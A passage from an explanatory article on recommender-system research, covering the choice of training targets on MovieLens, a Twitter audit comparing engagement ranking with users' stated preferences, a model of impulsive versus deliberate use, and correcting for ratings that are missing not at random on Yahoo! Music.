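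The survey also has a selection problem. The invitation appeared on the explore pages, so members who never went past the front page did not see it. The recommender changed how much people explored, so it may also have changed who answered. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but it does not guarantee that the 60 or so respondents in each group were comparable.

### Blending ratings and actions

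The simplest blend was a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns from the results of its own choices, taking into account what it knows about each option. It scored a film as

θ₁ × (percentile of predicted rating) + θ₂ × (percentile of predicted action)

The two weights started equal, and the bandit re-estimated them after each page of films, based on which films had received a positive action. Many bandits explore by adding a bonus for options with little data. Zhao and colleagues set this bonus to zero, reasoning that showing a whole page of films at once already gave enough variety. In effect, the bandit was a linear regression that the site updated continuously.

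The blend kept most of the increase in front-page activity, but its 48.4 explore-page views per member were not significantly more than the rating-trained recommender's 41.8. Zhao and colleagues see this as a way to get the engagement without the extra browsing. However, they tested each recommender only against the rating-trained one, so they did not compare the blend with the action-trained recommender directly. The gap between those two was about 24 page views, give or take 10 based on the published standard errors, so the reduction is likely but not certain. Whether it is a benefit depends on the correlation between browsing and dissatisfaction. The blend's negative action rate was about 2.4 times the rating-trained recommender's, and its satisfaction score of 3.00 was no better than the action-trained recommender's.

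The reward was still a positive action, so if members had often clicked on films they expected to dislike, the bandit would have learned to give the predicted rating a lower or even negative weight.

Including a film's release year and popularity brought the extra browsing back. Another version let the weights depend on the average of the films the member had been shown so far. It had the highest satisfaction score of the six, 3.17, though the difference was again not significant. It also had the highest negative action rate.

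### Training on return visits

The last recommender was trained for a goal closer to Netflix's goal of retaining members. If a member started another session within a week, the last recommendation of the earlier session received a reward of 1. A method called Q-learning passed part of that reward back to earlier recommendations. It estimates the value of showing a film as the immediate reward plus a discounted estimate of the best value obtainable afterwards.

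Members of this group did not come back significantly more often, and they took more negative actions than the rating-trained group. Their satisfaction was the lowest of the six groups at 2.62, though not significantly so. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their linear model was too simple and that they needed to know more about the circumstances in which people return.

The reward may also have been wrong for this site. When Sun, Akella and colleagues interviewed 17 active members, some described saving a list of interesting films in one visit, watching them over the following weeks or months, and coming back when the list ran out. A one-week reward counts such a visit as a failure, even though the member found more than enough to watch. Meta has since asked people directly whether they are likely to return for similar posts, as Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues describe in *Retentive Relevance*.

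### What the ratings could not show

The experiment shows that changing only a recommender's training target and the data that go with it can greatly change what people do on a site. It cannot show whether the target changed how people used the stars. Suppose a month of action-trained recommendations made members a little stricter, so that they gave a 3.5 to films they would once have given a 4. Those ratings would move from the positive to the negative count without any change of opinion. Worse recommendations would produce the same shift in the counts. To tell these explanations apart, both groups would have had to rate the same randomly chosen films before and after the month.

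A month is also a short time for a feedback loop to develop. The models learned from a year of activity across the whole site, and the participants' 92,289 ratings were a small part of it. A service that trains for years on the behaviour its own rankings produce could drift much further. The participants were volunteers on a site whose regular users rate films as a hobby, and people who rarely rate anything might respond differently to both recommenders.

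### Later comparisons

No exact repetition of the experiment appears to have been published. In 2025, Li and colleagues still listed the effect of different kinds of feedback on users' satisfaction as a question for future research. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) reports another field experiment on MovieLens, but it randomised which films the site recommended rather than the recommender's training target. It found that recommending a film changes what people expect of it and makes them more likely to watch it than visibility alone would.

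The nearest follow-up is *What Are We Optimizing For?*, a 2023 survey by Sun, Wu and colleagues in which 445 MovieLens members judged lists of twelve films from different models. A classic factorisation model trained on ratings scored 3.50 out of 5 for satisfaction, and four neural networks scored between 3.12 and 3.46. The scores did not line up with the training targets. The best neural network learned to tell films a member had rated from films they had not, and it scored statistically indistinguishably from the classic model. Another network predicted star ratings, as the classic model did, and scored only 3.14. The type of model and the target changed together, and members judged each list once instead of using the model's recommendations for a month.

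In *Evaluating Sequential Recommendations in the Wild*, Klimashevskaia, Alvsvåg and colleagues (2025) compared the usual factorisation model of the Norwegian streaming service TV 2 with one that also considered what the viewer had just watched. The usual model got slightly more clicks per recommendation shown, 1.73% against 1.65%. But after clicking, viewers watched at least half of the video 24.2% of the time with the usual model and 26.7% with the other. Here too, more clicks did not mean better choices, at least if watching half of a video is a sign of a good choice.

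*A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct later test of different targets. It reports two randomised experiments with the French public employment service, which compared job recommenders based on job seekers' stated criteria, past hires, past applications, and mixtures of these. Job seekers responded better to mixtures of stated criteria and predicted hires than to either alone. Recommenders that also used applications did better still, especially in clicks and applications.

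Bied and colleagues also explain why an application is an incomplete measure of a job's value. In their model, people apply whenever they expect a net gain, so an application shows that they expected one but not how large it was. If two vacancies are equally likely to attract an application but one is four times as likely to lead to a hire, that one is worth four times as much in the model. The loss from ranking by applications was modest, but the researchers measured it with a model estimated from application decisions and did not ask job seekers how satisfied they were with the recommendations.

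## Twitter: what the engagement-ranked feed showed and what users said they wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked 806 users of Twitter (renamed X in July 2023) about individual tweets. This gave more detailed evidence than the MovieLens satisfaction scores, for which about 60 people per recommender each gave a single verdict on their recent recommendations as a whole. The researchers compared the tweets that Twitter's algorithm put at the top of each person's feed with the latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data in February 2023.

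Twitter ranked tweets by predicted engagement. In April 2023 its algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. Twitter's own randomised experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with a chronological feed. If engagement reveals what people want, this means users preferred the algorithm. Users in the audit also stated their preferences directly.

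### How the audit worked

The participants were American adults from a paid online panel who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their personalised feed while covering the page so they could not read it yet. At the same time, the researchers requested the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the person followed. They left out advertisements.

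A survey then showed participants the tweets from both timelines in random order. For each tweet, they judged how happy, angry, sad or anxious the author was and how much of each emotion they felt themselves. They also said whether the tweet was about a political or social issue. If it was, they placed it on a scale from far left to far right, and said whether the author was hostile to the opposing political side and whether the tweet made them feel better or worse about each side. Finally, they answered yes, no or indifferent when asked whether they "want to be shown tweets like" this one when using Twitter.

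This design removes two of the problems that affect ordinary ratings. The survey covered all the collected tweets, not just those a participant cared enough to rate. Each participant also judged both timelines in one sitting, so a tendency to answer generously or strictly would affect both about equally. The sample was still not typical of Twitter, since 53% of participants were under 35 and 56% were Democrats, compared with 33% and 43% of the Twitter users in a national election survey.

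The question also asks about future tweets of the same kind, so it is closer to Netflix's thumb than to a star rating.

### All tweets and political tweets

The differences below are between the engagement-ranked and chronological timelines, measured in standard deviations of the answers about the chronological timeline. A positive number means the engagement-ranked timeline had more of the quality.

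| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Anger felt by the reader, political tweets only | +0.37 |
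| Happiness felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the opposing political side | +0.24 |
| Warmer feelings about the reader's political opponents | −0.17 |
| Warmer feelings about the reader's own side | +0.08 |

Overall, participants wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than those in the chronological timeline, but they wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological ones. Milli and colleagues tested 26 outcomes, and all the significant results, including these two, remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

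Both differences are small. Answers were scored as 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, so the standard deviation cannot be much more than one point. The overall advantage is therefore equivalent to at most about 6 in 100 answers moving up one step, for example from indifferent to yes. By this measure, an algorithm that had learned from each person's behaviour was barely better than showing the newest tweets first. For political tweets, the disadvantage is equivalent to at most about 18 in 100 answers moving down one step.

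The overall result was positive even though the political one was negative, so the algorithm must have picked non-political tweets that users preferred, or shown more of a kind of tweet they generally like better. Overall, then, users did want what the algorithm showed them, but engagement was a weak guide to their stated preferences and a slightly misleading one for politics.

The algorithm's tweets left readers feeling more of all four emotions. Milli and colleagues had expected readers to be happier and less angry, since platforms test their rankings for whether people come back. The increase in happiness is a reason not to call the feed simply unpleasant, but anger increased more than twice as much.

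The algorithm also influenced the chronological timeline, because people follow accounts it has shown them and users may learn to write the kind of tweet it promotes. The audit may therefore understate how much engagement ranking had changed what people saw. It also captures each feed at a single moment, so it cannot show whether seeing such tweets for months changes what people want.

### Ranking the same tweets by the answers

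Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build a third timeline for each participant, in what they call an exploratory analysis. They ranked the roughly twenty tweets in the survey by the person's stated preference and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. Someone who said yes to eight tweets, was indifferent to seven and said no to five would get all eight they said yes to and two of the seven, chosen at random.

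The timeline ranked by what users said they wanted had less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than the engagement-ranked one, in both the tweets and the readers' reactions. It was also less partisan and less hostile. The drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and the drop in hostility from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. A feed built this way could be calmer but expose people to fewer views they disagree with.

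The small size of the pool limits what this shows. The algorithm had selected about half the tweets for engagement. If few of the twenty were polite tweets from the other side, participants had little chance to say they wanted one, while a platform could search a far larger collection. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the opposing side. This greatly reduced such hostility without increasing readers' exposure to their own side. Ties are common when there are only three possible answers, so a platform can add another goal without overruling a stated preference.

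The one-sidedness may be specific to politics. Milli and colleagues cite a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues in which ranking by stated preferences reduced the share of posts from people of the user's own race or religion, while engagement ranking increased it. People may favour their own ethnic group without thinking about it but favour their own party deliberately. If so, asking them to reflect would weaken only the first tendency.

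The third timeline also had a survey answer for every tweet, an advantage no working service has. Platforms that use surveys in ranking have to predict most of the answers.

### How more engagement can mean less utility

The audit measured a gap between engagement and stated preference but did not explain how it arises. Kleinberg and colleagues offer one explanation with a model in which each user has an impulsive self and a deliberate self.

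In the model, a session has two phases. In the first, the deliberate self is still getting something from the feed. Each post is worth v̄ on average, and reading it means giving up W, the value of whatever else the person could be doing, so the average net gain is v̄ − W per post. The deliberate self's interest again survives each post with probability q, so the phase lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average.

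In the second phase, the deliberate self is finished and would like to leave. But the impulsive self still takes the next post with probability p each time. This adds p/(1 − p) posts on average, and each costs W and gives nothing in return. Adding the two phases together gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p)

The deliberate self also decides whether to open the app. If the expected utility is negative, the user doesn't open it and the session length is zero.

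The platform can observe the session length but not the utility. In this invented example, W is 1 throughout:

| Feed | v̄ | q | p | Posts per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| More posts worth reading | 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Harder to put down | 3 | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |
| Slower to deliver the same thing | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Much harder to put down | 3 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

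Three changes each double the session from five posts to ten, but one doubles the user's utility and the other two halve it. The fourth row involves no impulsive behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues' example is a long series of instructional videos where a single short one would have been enough. They prove that, in their model, the most engaging content can be worse for the user than the best available content in only these two ways: it has a higher p, or it has a higher q and a lower v̄.

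The last row represents a user who quits "cold turkey". As p rises from zero, sessions get longer and utility falls, until at p = 10/11 the average session has 15 posts and utility is zero. Beyond that point the user stops visiting. A platform that tunes its feed by session length would see its metric improve steadily until the user suddenly left. However, if posts that are harder to put down are also more valuable, the best p for the user may be above zero, though below the p that maximises engagement.

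### What surveys add to the model

Surveys produce far less data than behaviour does, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to find out what kind of content a platform has. The simplest check is whether changes that raise engagement also raise satisfaction. If they do, the platform can keep learning from its behavioural data, but if satisfaction falls, it should rely on engagement less.

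A platform could also ask users how much they had wanted to view. In the third row of the table, users want five posts and view ten. The five extra posts equal p/(1 − p), which gives p = 5/6. In the fourth row, users want all ten posts, so their answers would show no problem, even though their utility has also halved. Minimising unwanted use would also be a poor goal, since someone who never opens the app has no unwanted use.

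The third method is to ask people after each session how happy they were with the time they spent, and compare the answers across session lengths. In the model, satisfaction rises with length among sufficiently long sessions if q is greater than p, and falls if p is greater than q. If the two are equal, the deliberate self wanted an average of (t + 1)/2 posts in a session of t posts. Each additional post then adds v̄/2 in value and subtracts W, so satisfaction rises with length only if v̄ is more than twice W. If satisfaction first rises and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to put down, and the platform might help people limit their use.

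All this requires the survey scale to mean the same thing after a long session as after a short one. If people feel guilty about an hour of scrolling and rate it lower, satisfaction will appear to fall as sessions get longer, even when people got good value from them. The model allows for random noise in the answers, but an error that depends on session length could lead the platform to the wrong conclusion.

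The Twitter audit is consistent with the model if angry political tweets tend to have a high p and a low v̄. But the audit has no data on how people scrolled, so it can't be used to estimate p. It shows that the two kinds of preference differed, which could also happen if, for example, people reply to tweets they dislike to argue with them.

### Feeds built from stated preferences in 2026

Several newer studies let people shape whole feeds. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, 20 young adults arranged posts from a set of 15 into an ideal news feed for a fictional person, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. The researchers compared these feeds with a ranking of the posts by total Facebook engagement, using a similarity measure that gives most weight to the top of the list. The participants' feeds were 0.67 standard deviations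 less similar to the engagement ranking than randomly ordered feeds were. Random feeds ignore engagement, so participants seem to have moved popular posts down, or left them out, because of the qualities that made them popular.

The researchers selected participants who showed a gap between their stated and revealed preferences. This excluded few people, since 34 of the 38 who were otherwise eligible showed one, but the test was easy to meet. With ten whole coins to divide among eight posts, participants had to give at least three posts one coin or none, and engaging with a low-quality post among them was enough to count as a gap. The engagement ranking was also the same for everyone, so the study compared individual judgements with the behaviour of a crowd, whereas Twitter's algorithm made predictions for each user.

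These feeds were about as politically mixed as the engagement ranking. The apparent contradiction with the Twitter audit may reflect the study's design. The researchers had built a politically varied set of posts, and participants were designing a good feed for someone else. Many named diversity as one of its values, and people may recommend more balanced news to others than they would choose for themselves.

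In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 400 participants each wrote a short description of a feed for their own use. Half of them then answered a language model's questions about the feed's purpose, topics and tone, and the others wrote a second description with some written guidance. A language model ranked posts from the social network Bluesky according to each description, and participants compared their two feeds. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview, 29% preferred the one based on their first description, and 23% had no preference. Written guidance made no significant difference.

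An earlier pilot with 102 people found almost no overall preference for the interview feeds (40% against 38%). The interviews often collected many minor wishes, which diluted the one thing the person cared about most. One participant mainly wanted positive posts but got a feed focused on fashion. Popowski and colleagues changed the questions and had people rate the importance of each answer, which probably helped, although the larger study differed in other ways too. A sincere preference can still produce a poor feed if the system has no measure of how much it matters to the person. Neither study included an engagement-ranked feed, so they show that some ways of asking people what they want work better than others, but they don't show that asking works better than ranking by engagement.

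The larger study also found a change in how people used the rating scale. Everyone wrote the first description before being randomly assigned to a group, so the first feeds should have been equally good in both groups. But people who had been through the interview rated the posts in them lower, and the odds of a higher rating were 1.36 times as great for the others. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview made people think harder about what they wanted and so become more demanding. The lower ratings may also be a contrast effect, since participants judged the first feed next to one that was often better. A service that introduced such interviews could therefore improve its feeds and still see its average rating fall. Comparing two feeds rated by the same person avoids this problem.

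In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested a browser extension of the same name for YouTube Shorts, in which users write down what they want to see more of or avoid. While they watch, the extension occasionally prompts them to say whether a video fits one of these preferences, or suggests a new one. It then inserts and removes videos and simulates viewing behaviour to steer YouTube's own algorithm. In a ten-day trial with 15 people, wanted videos made up 49.3% of the feed with Compass, compared with 20.3% with a version in which users had to update their preferences and start the steering themselves. Users refined their preferences an average of 11.5 times with Compass and 0.14 times with the other version.

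Both groups had a tool for stating preferences and neither used plain YouTube, so the comparison shows the value of prompting people. But Barua and colleagues measured success against users' written preferences, which users could broaden along the way. Someone who extends "science facts" to include history will have more matching videos even if the feed stays the same. The same weakness affects the watch-time result, in which Compass users spent 58.7% of their watch time on wanted videos, against 21.0% in the other group. The trial is encouraging, but a fairer test would have both groups rate a random sample of their videos without reference to the written preferences.

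A larger experiment on Bluesky compared an engagement-ranked feed with alternatives in everyday use, but did not build any of the alternatives from users' stated preferences. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 Bluesky users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. The engagement-ranked feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with a chronological feed. The third feed gave less prominence to toxic posts and very frequent posters, and more to constructive posts. After the election, its users reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement-ranked feed did.

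The Bluesky result supports the Twitter audit with evidence from actual use. Milli and colleagues surveyed people about one tweet at a time, and people may judge tweets more severely that way than while scrolling. The Bluesky users reported on weeks of use and still did not favour the engagement-ranked feed. But the researchers chose what to demote, so the result does not show that people would have asked for a feed with those posts demoted.

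### Whether people gave the respectable answer

Economists often trust people's choices more than their answers, partly because respondents may say what they think a researcher wants to hear. Someone who enjoys angry political tweets might be embarrassed to ask for more of them. If so, the −0.18 for political tweets would reflect social desirability, and the algorithm's ranking would match people's preferences better than their answers do. The difference amounts to at most about 18 answers in 100 moving by one step, so a modest tendency to disown the angriest tweets could account for all of it.

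The audit contains some evidence against this. Participants trying to look civil or fair-minded should have rejected attacks on both sides, but ranking by their answers mainly removed attacks on their own side. They were willing to tell a researcher that they wanted partisan and even hostile tweets, as long as the hostility was aimed at the other party. They may still have hidden other tastes.

To avoid the problem, the study of young adults had participants design a feed for a fictional person, so that nobody had to defend their own habits. This removes one reason to pretend, but it asks people what is good for others instead of what they want, and their answers to that may be even more respectable.

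A better check is whether any of people's behaviour agrees with what they say. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X how important 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, were to them. A language model identified the values expressed in posts from the accounts they followed. The values these accounts expressed most often tended to be the ones the person considered important, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values X's algorithm amplified among those same accounts tended slightly to be ones the person considered less important, with a correlation of −0.15.

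Likes and reposts also correlated with people's stated values (between 0.22 and 0.41 for Democrats and Republicans), but replies hardly did (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). If people stated these values merely for show, it would be odd for the values to match their follows, likes and reposts but not their replies. Follows and reposts are public, though, so people may also use them to make an impression.

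Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts they object to, and that the algorithm then shows them more such posts. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. This would explain part of the gap without assuming that users scroll impulsively or answer dishonestly, since a person can deliberately argue with a post and sincerely not want another like it. The evidence is thin. Replies were only 6.8% of engagement, and the researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies in all, which suggests about 65 replies. They say the explanation still needs a causal test.

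*News Customization with AI* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing whether people act on such preferences when it is easy to do so. The study's news app let users choose how complex or opinionated an article was, while the event it covered stayed the same. A significant fraction wanted news that matched their politics, but most kept choosing less opinionated and more factual versions. Having this choice brought what people read closer to what they said they preferred, and made them more satisfied with their news. Users of an experimental app may also want to make a good impression, but that is harder to keep up when they have to read the articles they choose. At least some of the stated dislike of heated political content therefore seems to be a preference people will act on if they can choose before seeing the content.

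## Yahoo! Music: ratings of chosen songs and of random songs

In the Twitter audit, participants answered questions about every tweet the researchers had collected. Most services have only the ratings people volunteer about items they happen to come across. Learning what those ratings leave out requires asking the same people about randomly chosen items, as Marlin, Zemel and colleagues did in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012). Their participants listened to LaunchCast, Yahoo! Music's internet radio service, which played each listener a personal stream of songs. Listeners could influence the stream only by giving ratings on a five-point scale.

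### Two sets of ratings from the same people

Between August 22 and September 12, 2006, 35,786 listeners joined the study through a link in the LaunchCast player. Each listener rated ten songs drawn at random from a pool of 1,000. For each song, they were given the artist, the title and a 30-second clip. The pool was randomly selected from songs that already had at least 500 ratings, so it excluded obscure music. The researchers compared these ratings with those the same people had given to pool songs during ordinary listening. Most of the analysis covers the 5,400 participants with at least ten ordinary-listening ratings of pool songs.

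Fours and fives were many times rarer among the random songs than among the songs listeners chose to rate. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (Archimbaud, Alfons and Wilms, 2024) describes both distributions for 2,361 of the more active raters. For the chosen songs, one star was the most common rating and five stars came second. For the random songs, each higher rating was rarer than the one below it, and there were very few fives.

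People did not seem to use the stars differently in the study. In about 1,700 cases, a listener had rated the same song both in the study and during ordinary listening, and Marlin and colleagues found that the two ratings agreed well. A scale shift is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, though these were all songs the listener had already cared enough to rate. Half a minute is little time to judge an unfamiliar song, and some one-star ratings might have risen to three stars after a few plays.

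### When listeners rate a song

The study also asked listeners how often they rate a song they hear, depending on what they think of it. The last column of the table uses the ratings themselves to estimate the chance that LaunchCast has a listener's rating of a song on record, given the rating the listener would give. For each rating, the researchers took the share of all listener–song pairs with that rating in LaunchCast's records and divided it by the rating's share among the random songs, using data from 400 participants.

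| Opinion of the song | Rate it "very often" | Rate it "often" or "very often" | Stars | Chance of a recorded rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 77.6% | 90.0% | 1 | 1.4% |
| Don't like | 64.2% | 86.7% | 2 | 1.1% |
| Neutral | 36.5% | 63.3% | 3 | 2.7% |
| Like | 72.6% | 97.9% | 4 | 6.3% |
| Love | 93.9% | 99.4% | 5 | 22.5% |

Listeners say they rate songs they love or hate and often ignore the rest. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems*, call this an apathy effect and attribute it to how LaunchCast worked. Rating a hated song made the service play it less, but listeners gained little by rating a song that was merely all right. Other services give people different reasons to rate, so the pattern will differ between services. On YouTube in 2009, for example, about 90% of star ratings were fives.

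Listeners said they rated hated songs nearly as often as loved ones, but a five-star opinion was sixteen times as likely to be recorded as a one-star opinion. This is probably because LaunchCast adapted to their ratings, so they seldom heard songs they would have hated, while a favorite could play repeatedly until they rated it. If so, LaunchCast's choice of songs affected which opinions were recorded more than listeners' decisions about whether to rate the songs they heard.

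The Yahoo! data can't settle this, because they don't show whether a user never encountered an unrated item or encountered it and passed it over. Ling, Yang and colleagues (2012) point out in *Response Aware Model-Based Collaborative Filtering* that either may be the case. "Very often" is also a vague answer, which could mean half the time to one listener and nearly always to another.

One star was still the most common recorded rating, because there were so many songs that each listener would have given one star.

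### Missing not at random

Statisticians distinguish three ways data can be missing. Ratings are missing completely at random if the chance that one is absent does not depend on any rating, as with the ten random songs. They are missing at random if that chance depends only on ratings the service has. They are missing not at random if it depends on the absent ratings themselves, for example because people are less likely to rate songs they dislike. In the earlier notation, P(O = 1 | v, c, x) then still depends on v, the person's opinion.

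If LaunchCast had chosen songs using only a listener's past ratings, and listeners had rated everything they heard, the recorded ratings would still be higher than those of random songs, but a model that made full use of the past ratings could allow for the difference. Marlin and colleagues therefore do not treat the gap between the two distributions as proof that ratings were missing not at random. They also rely on listeners' own answers, including those of the 65% who said that their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it.

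A model that ignores how people choose which songs to rate learns what they think of those songs, then applies it to songs they have not rated. Marlin and colleagues give an extreme example in which a service records only five-star ratings. A model trained on them will predict five stars for everything. The usual test, which compares predictions with recorded ratings hidden from the model, would show no error even if users would give every unrated item one star.

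The actual errors were also large. Marlin and colleagues trained a model that groups listeners by taste, using only ratings from ordinary listening, and tested it on the random songs. Its predictions were off by 1.21 stars on average. When they gave the model the table's five probabilities that a rating is recorded, the average error fell to 0.71 stars.

In *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, Marlin and Zemel (2009) then tested such models on both chosen and random songs. The model that ignored the missing ratings was significantly better at predicting ratings of chosen songs, but significantly worse on random ones. A company that ran only the ordinary test, on chosen songs, would therefore have picked the wrong model. The Netflix Prize also tested only on items users had chosen to rate, so it could not have revealed such a reversal.

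Each listener's stars kept their meaning, but the predicted rating of an unheard song did not, because it estimated the rating the listener would give if the song were among those they hear and choose to rate.

### Weighting ratings by their chance of being observed

Suppose a listener would give 5 stars to 20 songs out of 100 and 1.5 stars to the other 80. The true average is (20 × 5 + 80 × 1.5)/100 = 2.2. The listener rates half of the liked songs and 5% of the others, which makes ten 5s and four 1.5s. The average of these 14 ratings is (50 + 6)/14 = 4.0.

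If the two chances are known, the average can be corrected. Each rated song that the listener likes counts as 1/0.5 = 2 songs, and each other rated song counts as 1/0.05 = 20. The weighted total is 10 × 2 × 5 + 4 × 20 × 1.5 = 220, and dividing by 100 songs gives 2.2 again.

Survey researchers have long used such weights, and platforms can use them for people who ignore a survey. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, applied them to the training and testing of recommenders, under the name inverse propensity scoring. The propensity Pᵤᵢ is the chance that user u's rating of item i is on record. To estimate the average of some quantity δᵤᵢ, such as a model's squared error, over all N pairs of users and items, they calculate

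(1/N) × Σ δᵤᵢ / Pᵤᵢ

where the sum covers only the pairs with a recorded rating. A pair enters the sum with probability Pᵤᵢ and then contributes δᵤᵢ/Pᵤᵢ, so its average contribution is δᵤᵢ, the same as if every rating were on record. The formula does not require any assumption about how people's tastes are distributed.

In the invented example, the weights change which of two crude predictors looks better:

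| Predicted rating for every song | Average error, 14 rated songs | Average error, all 100 songs | Weighted estimate from the 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 stars | 1.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 1.5 stars | 2.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Schnabel and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in a simulation based on MovieLens. They filled in every missing rating so that they knew the true errors. One set of predictions gave five stars to many one-star films. Its true average error was 0.102 stars, but the ordinary test put it at 0.011, which made it look better than a set that was four times as accurate. The weighted estimate was correct to three decimal places.

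They trained a matrix factorisation model with each squared error divided by its propensity, which reduced the mean squared error on Yahoo!'s random songs from 1.89 to 0.99. They also asked 290 paid participants to find the coat they would most like to buy in a simulated online shop, then rate 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. For the coats, the error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09. *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback* (2019) reports that the ratings of chosen and random items differed less for the coats than for the songs, so there was less to correct.

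### When the weights fail

Outside a simulation, nobody knows the propensities of ratings that users choose to give. If an analyst assumed that the listener in the invented example rates 10% of the less-liked songs, when the true figure is 5%, each of those ratings would get a weight of 10 and the estimated average would be 1.6. An error in a pair's propensity multiplies the pair's expected contribution by the true propensity divided by the assumed one.

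For the songs, Schnabel and colleagues estimated one propensity for each star value from 5% of the random ratings (about 2,700), so the large improvement depended on a random sample that most services don't have. For the coats, they predicted the propensities from recorded features, such as the participant's age group and whether the shop had promoted the coat. This method needs no random sample, but it works only if those features capture everything that links liking an item with rating it.

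They also report that weighting the ratings did no worse than leaving them unweighted, even with very poor estimates. In that simulation, however, the chance of a rating being recorded depended only on its star value, which is what their estimation method assumes. Marlin and colleagues had less success when their model had to learn the recording chances along with people's tastes, even though they started it from the values in the table. It still did better than a model that ignored the problem, but its error was far above 0.71, and it tended to treat nearly all the missing ratings as twos.

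Correct weights can also give unstable results when some propensities are small. If the listener happened to rate three of the less-liked songs instead of four, the estimate would be 1.9, and with five it would be 2.5. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by 100 narrows this range to between 2.1 and 2.4 but adds a small bias.

Weighting cannot correct for items the service never shows. If LaunchCast stopped playing the 80 less-liked songs, their propensity would be zero and the only ratings left would be 5s. The original formula would give an average of 1.0, as if the listener had rated every missing song zero. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead would give 5.0.

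### How retraining repeats the selection

Every time a recommender retrains on ratings, it changes which items people see and can therefore rate.

Suppose the station retrains on the 14 ratings and starts to play mostly songs of the kind this listener rated highly. In the next period the listener rates 90% of the liked songs and 1% of the others, so the service can expect eighteen 5s and about one 1.5. The average recorded rating rises from 4.0 to about 4.85, although the listener's opinions and use of the stars have not changed. The rise does show that the station now plays more of what this listener likes. But the next model will be trained on almost no ratings of the other 80 songs, so any errors in its predictions for them are unlikely to be corrected.

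Retraining corrects overestimated ratings better than underestimated ones. For example, a station might play only songs with a predicted rating above 3.5. Suppose listeners would rate two songs 4 on average, but the first three ratings happen to average 4.3 for one and 2.7 for the other. The first song keeps collecting ratings and settles near 4. The second stays at 2.7 through every later round of training because nobody hears it. If a song's early ratings were too high, the station would stop playing it once enough people had rated it to bring its predicted rating below 3.5.

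LaunchCast listeners used ratings to steer their stations. When a service ranks items by clicks or watch time, it may stop showing an item that people would rate highly but seldom click on. The item's predicted rating is then based on a few old ratings or on ratings of other items.

The Yahoo! data are consistent with uneven exposure. According to *Candidate Set Sampling for Evaluating Top-N Recommendation* (2023), the number of ratings per song had a Gini index of 0.56 in ordinary listening and 0.08 in the random sample, where 0 means every song has the same number of ratings. Some of the concentration in ordinary listening must reflect which songs were popular.

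*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated feedback loops between users and several types of recommender, starting from real records of Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening. At each step, a simulated user takes a recommended item with a fixed probability and otherwise chooses independently. The recommender retrains on these choices at regular intervals. In a comparison of the final states of different runs, users who were more likely to follow recommendations appeared to consume a wider variety of items. Within each run, however, the variety of items that individuals consumed fell over time with every recommender.

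The simulation does not show that recommendations caused this decline. How often users followed recommendations mainly affected the level of variety, not how it changed over time. When simulated users choose independently, 80% of the items they consider are already popular or were chosen by them before, and this alone could narrow their consumption. Barlacchi and colleagues left out ratings because a rating is a one-off judgement and they wanted to follow repeated consumption. Their results therefore concern what people encounter, and only indirectly what a rating model would learn.

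A service can collect some ratings that don't depend on its recommender's choices by showing a share of items at random, as the music app Piki does. *Evaluating Music Recommendations with Binary Feedback for Multiple Stakeholders* (2021) describes Piki data in which 34% of the songs were random and each rating is labeled by whether the song was random or personalized. The chance of showing a song at random is known and can be kept above zero for every song. The drawback is that users hear more songs they don't like, and Piki's users disliked 61% of all the songs they rated.

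### Recovering ratings from a single snapshot

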